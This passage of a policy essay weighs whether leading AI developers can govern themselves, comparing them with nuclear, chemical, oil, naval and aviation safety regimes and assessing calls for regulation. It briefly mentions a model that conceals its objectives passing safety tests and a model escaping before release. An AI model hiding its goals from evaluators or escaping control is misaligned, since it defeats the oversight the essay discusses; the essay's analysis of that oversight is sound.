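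By 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox had thought outside verification could help separate clean companies from dirty ones, but their data end in 1996, which is too early to show whether it did.

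### How AI compares

Both industries had a lot to lose from another disaster, but only the nuclear industry gave its members much reason to fear being caught. They also differed in several other ways that matter for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemicals | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 utilities | Up to 160 of about 1,500 companies | A handful in the United States, plus Chinese rivals |
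| Little competition | Mostly | No | No |
| Visible performance | Inspectors grade every plant | Companies graded themselves at first | Evaluators inside some companies |
| Real penalties | Dearer insurance, shutdowns | None used in the first decade | None from the industry itself |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC | Not linked to the code | Weak and unpredictable |
| Recoverable accidents | Yes, so far | Yes, for the industry | Only the smaller ones |

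Of the conditions for self-governance, AI developers come closest to meeting the one that the group be small. There are so few main American companies that each would quickly notice if another stopped cooperating. But Chinese developers are only months behind and wouldn't be part of the group.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. Rees notes that regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility lost little by telling another about a faulty valve. INPO borrows employees from one utility to inspect another. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see research worth billions of dollars to OpenAI. Neutral evaluators such as METR avoid this problem, but a company that lets them in voluntarily can decide what they may publish.

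AI safety is also hard to grade. A nuclear inspector can compare 66 sites by counting their emergency shutdowns and leaking pipes. But an AI company that controls its models well may have the same record as one that has been lucky, and a model that conceals its objectives could pass a test it should fail.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 to support safety research and share good practice. Members later agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Unlike INPO, the Forum can't inspect and grade its members, and it can't penalize them. Its powers are closer to those of early Responsible Care, but weaker in one respect, because the chemical association required its members to report on themselves each year.

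The Forum would face legal difficulties if it tried to operate like INPO. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. An agreement between rivals to release fewer products would look even more like a cartel. Developers therefore have a good reason to want the government involved, even if they all trust each other.

A stronger Forum could also end up like the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying for the oil companies, whereas INPO deals only with nuclear safety. Industry officials told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the petroleum institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government adopted many of these standards as regulations. From 2004 to 2009, the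 death rate of offshore workers per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

Government oversight of AI companies is much less clear than the NRC's oversight of nuclear plants. In August 2026, AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the federal government review their most advanced models, but the government didn't publish its terms (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to release the framework. On September 29, the companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". Two months later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws and "no real enforcement".

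California's Senate Bill 53 is a binding law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) predicts that the way the state implements it will affect AI policy around the world. But its fines are too small to deter a company as rich as Anthropic.

The federal government has sometimes intervened anyway. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation plans were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Fear of government intervention could encourage companies to behave well, as fear of the NRC did, but it works less well when they can't tell which behavior would prevent intervention.

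The last condition is that people can learn from an accident and carry on. Three Mile Island met it almost perfectly, because it terrified the industry without killing anyone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may have done something similar for AI. Within about ten weeks, the industry had an employees' petition, a White House accord and a promise from Anthropic to admit evaluators. But INPO has had more than four decades to improve. AI companies may not get that long, and they can't learn from an accident that nobody survives.

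On these conditions, AI self-governance today looks more like early Responsible Care than like INPO. King and Lenox observe that pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which public relations could also repair. A hostile superintelligence, by contrast, would endanger all AI developers directly, and public relations would not protect them. This shared danger gives developers a better motive to be careful, but not a way to check whether their rivals are being careful too.

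### What developers are asking for

Many developers now say they can't manage alone. The July 2026 employee petition "Pacing the Frontier", whose signers include senior executives, asks the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios reported that the signers blame "intense competitive pressure" for the deadlock.

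The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In its endorsement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI said that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. A company would be comfortable with a text it had helped to write, though this doesn't make the employees insincere.

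Amodei's November essay is much more specific. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five parts of the law Amodei wants, each of which would supply something that self-governance lacks.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | Visible performance |
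| Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release | Real penalties and a regulator |
| Evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access | Visible performance |
| Companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one | A slower race |
| The law limits how fast AI advances across the industry | A slower race |

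Outside testing would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

The power to block training is the most far-reaching. In June, Amodei had already said that governments should block or reverse the release of unsafe models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But a regulator that could act only at release might be too late, because a model can escape or be stolen before then, and a company can use it to build a stronger one without ever releasing it.

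### Why they might be asking

Developers seem to be admitting that shared danger isn't enough. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others were safe. The nuclear industry has the same problem, since every company in it is exposed to the failures of the worst one. Amodei's admission is limited, though, because he imagines a company other than his own defecting. A company can also sincerely believe it is being careful and be wrong, as the bankers and Stockton Rush suggest, which is another reason for outside checks.

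Trump's adviser David Sacks thinks the aim is to shut out rivals. He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs, which big companies can absorb but which don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This economic argument is stronger than his suggestion in September that Jacob Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

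If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.07 percent of Anthropic's current annual revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a $500 million-a-year company. Lawfare reports that some proposals exempt companies with revenue below $500 million for this reason, though startups dispute that the exemption spares them. A sensible threshold would address most of Sacks's objection about small custom models, because Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, but it wouldn't help a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

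Different parts of the plan also favor different companies. An industry-wide speed limit could protect Anthropic's lead. Mandatory waiting would hurt whichever company had the strongest model, because that company would have the most to gain from using it. A power to block training would let the government veto Anthropic's next model, and an adviser to that government accuses Anthropic of scheming. A company interested only in hurting its rivals would be unlikely to ask for that power.

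A more cynical possibility is that developers ask for laws because they don't expect to get them. The September appeals ran into "political intransigence", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If a law would cost a company $5 billion a year and has a 5 percent chance of passing, supporting it has an expected cost of $250 million a year, while the company gets good publicity immediately.

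How companies respond to bills that could pass is better evidence than their general calls for regulation. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts are a strong reason to doubt that OpenAI's calls for regulation are sincere, although a company could sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state ones.

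Anthropic has a more consistent record. Its June legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company has since given the evaluator METR access, though no law required it. But the framework would also override some state laws on the subjects it covers.

For Anthropic, the evidence favors a real admission, along with some commercial advantage. For OpenAI, it is harder to dismiss the suspicion that it asked for regulation because asking cost little. The coming year will provide a better test, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One expert told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, while another thought some Republicans might cooperate. If the chance that the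 imagined $5 billion law passes rises to 50 percent, the expected cost of supporting it rises to $2.5 billion. A company that still lobbies for the same text then, including the power to block its own training, will deserve more trust than one that starts objecting to the drafting.

### The case for trusting developers

The best argument for leaving decisions to developers is that nobody else understands the technology as well. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that a government body could never match private industry's expertise in oil and nuclear power (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). Devanney contrasts INPO's experienced operators with the NRC's "paperwork pushers". AI also changes much faster than reactors, so a detailed rule could be obsolete before it took effect. And a government can misuse the power to block a model, for instance to punish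 a company it dislikes.

The U.S. Navy shows how much an organization can achieve with its own experts. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy established a new safety system, SUBSAFE, in 54 days, and it hasn't lost a certified submarine since. Submariners had always shared the danger, but SUBSAFE changed how the Navy managed it. The system separated the people responsible for cost and schedule from those who decide which designs are acceptable, and had a third group check compliance.

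An AI company could copy this by giving its safety team a veto over training and release. But unlike the Navy, an AI company can lose customers when its product is late, and its chief executive could revoke the veto under pressure from a rival. A law could prevent that without requiring officials to understand every detail of the model.

American aviation regulators draw on industry expertise by letting some engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on the regulators' behalf. The Deepwater commission praised this arrangement in 2011. But after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators blamed the accidents partly on regulators who had delegated too much to Boeing.

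An engineer at OpenAI may be the best person to estimate that a training run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but is no better qualified than anyone else to decide whether 8 billion people should accept that risk. Someone whose salary doesn't depend on the answer also needs to check the estimate. INPO's inspectors came from the nuclear industry and knew it well, but a plant that ignored them risked losing its insurance and being visited by the NRC.
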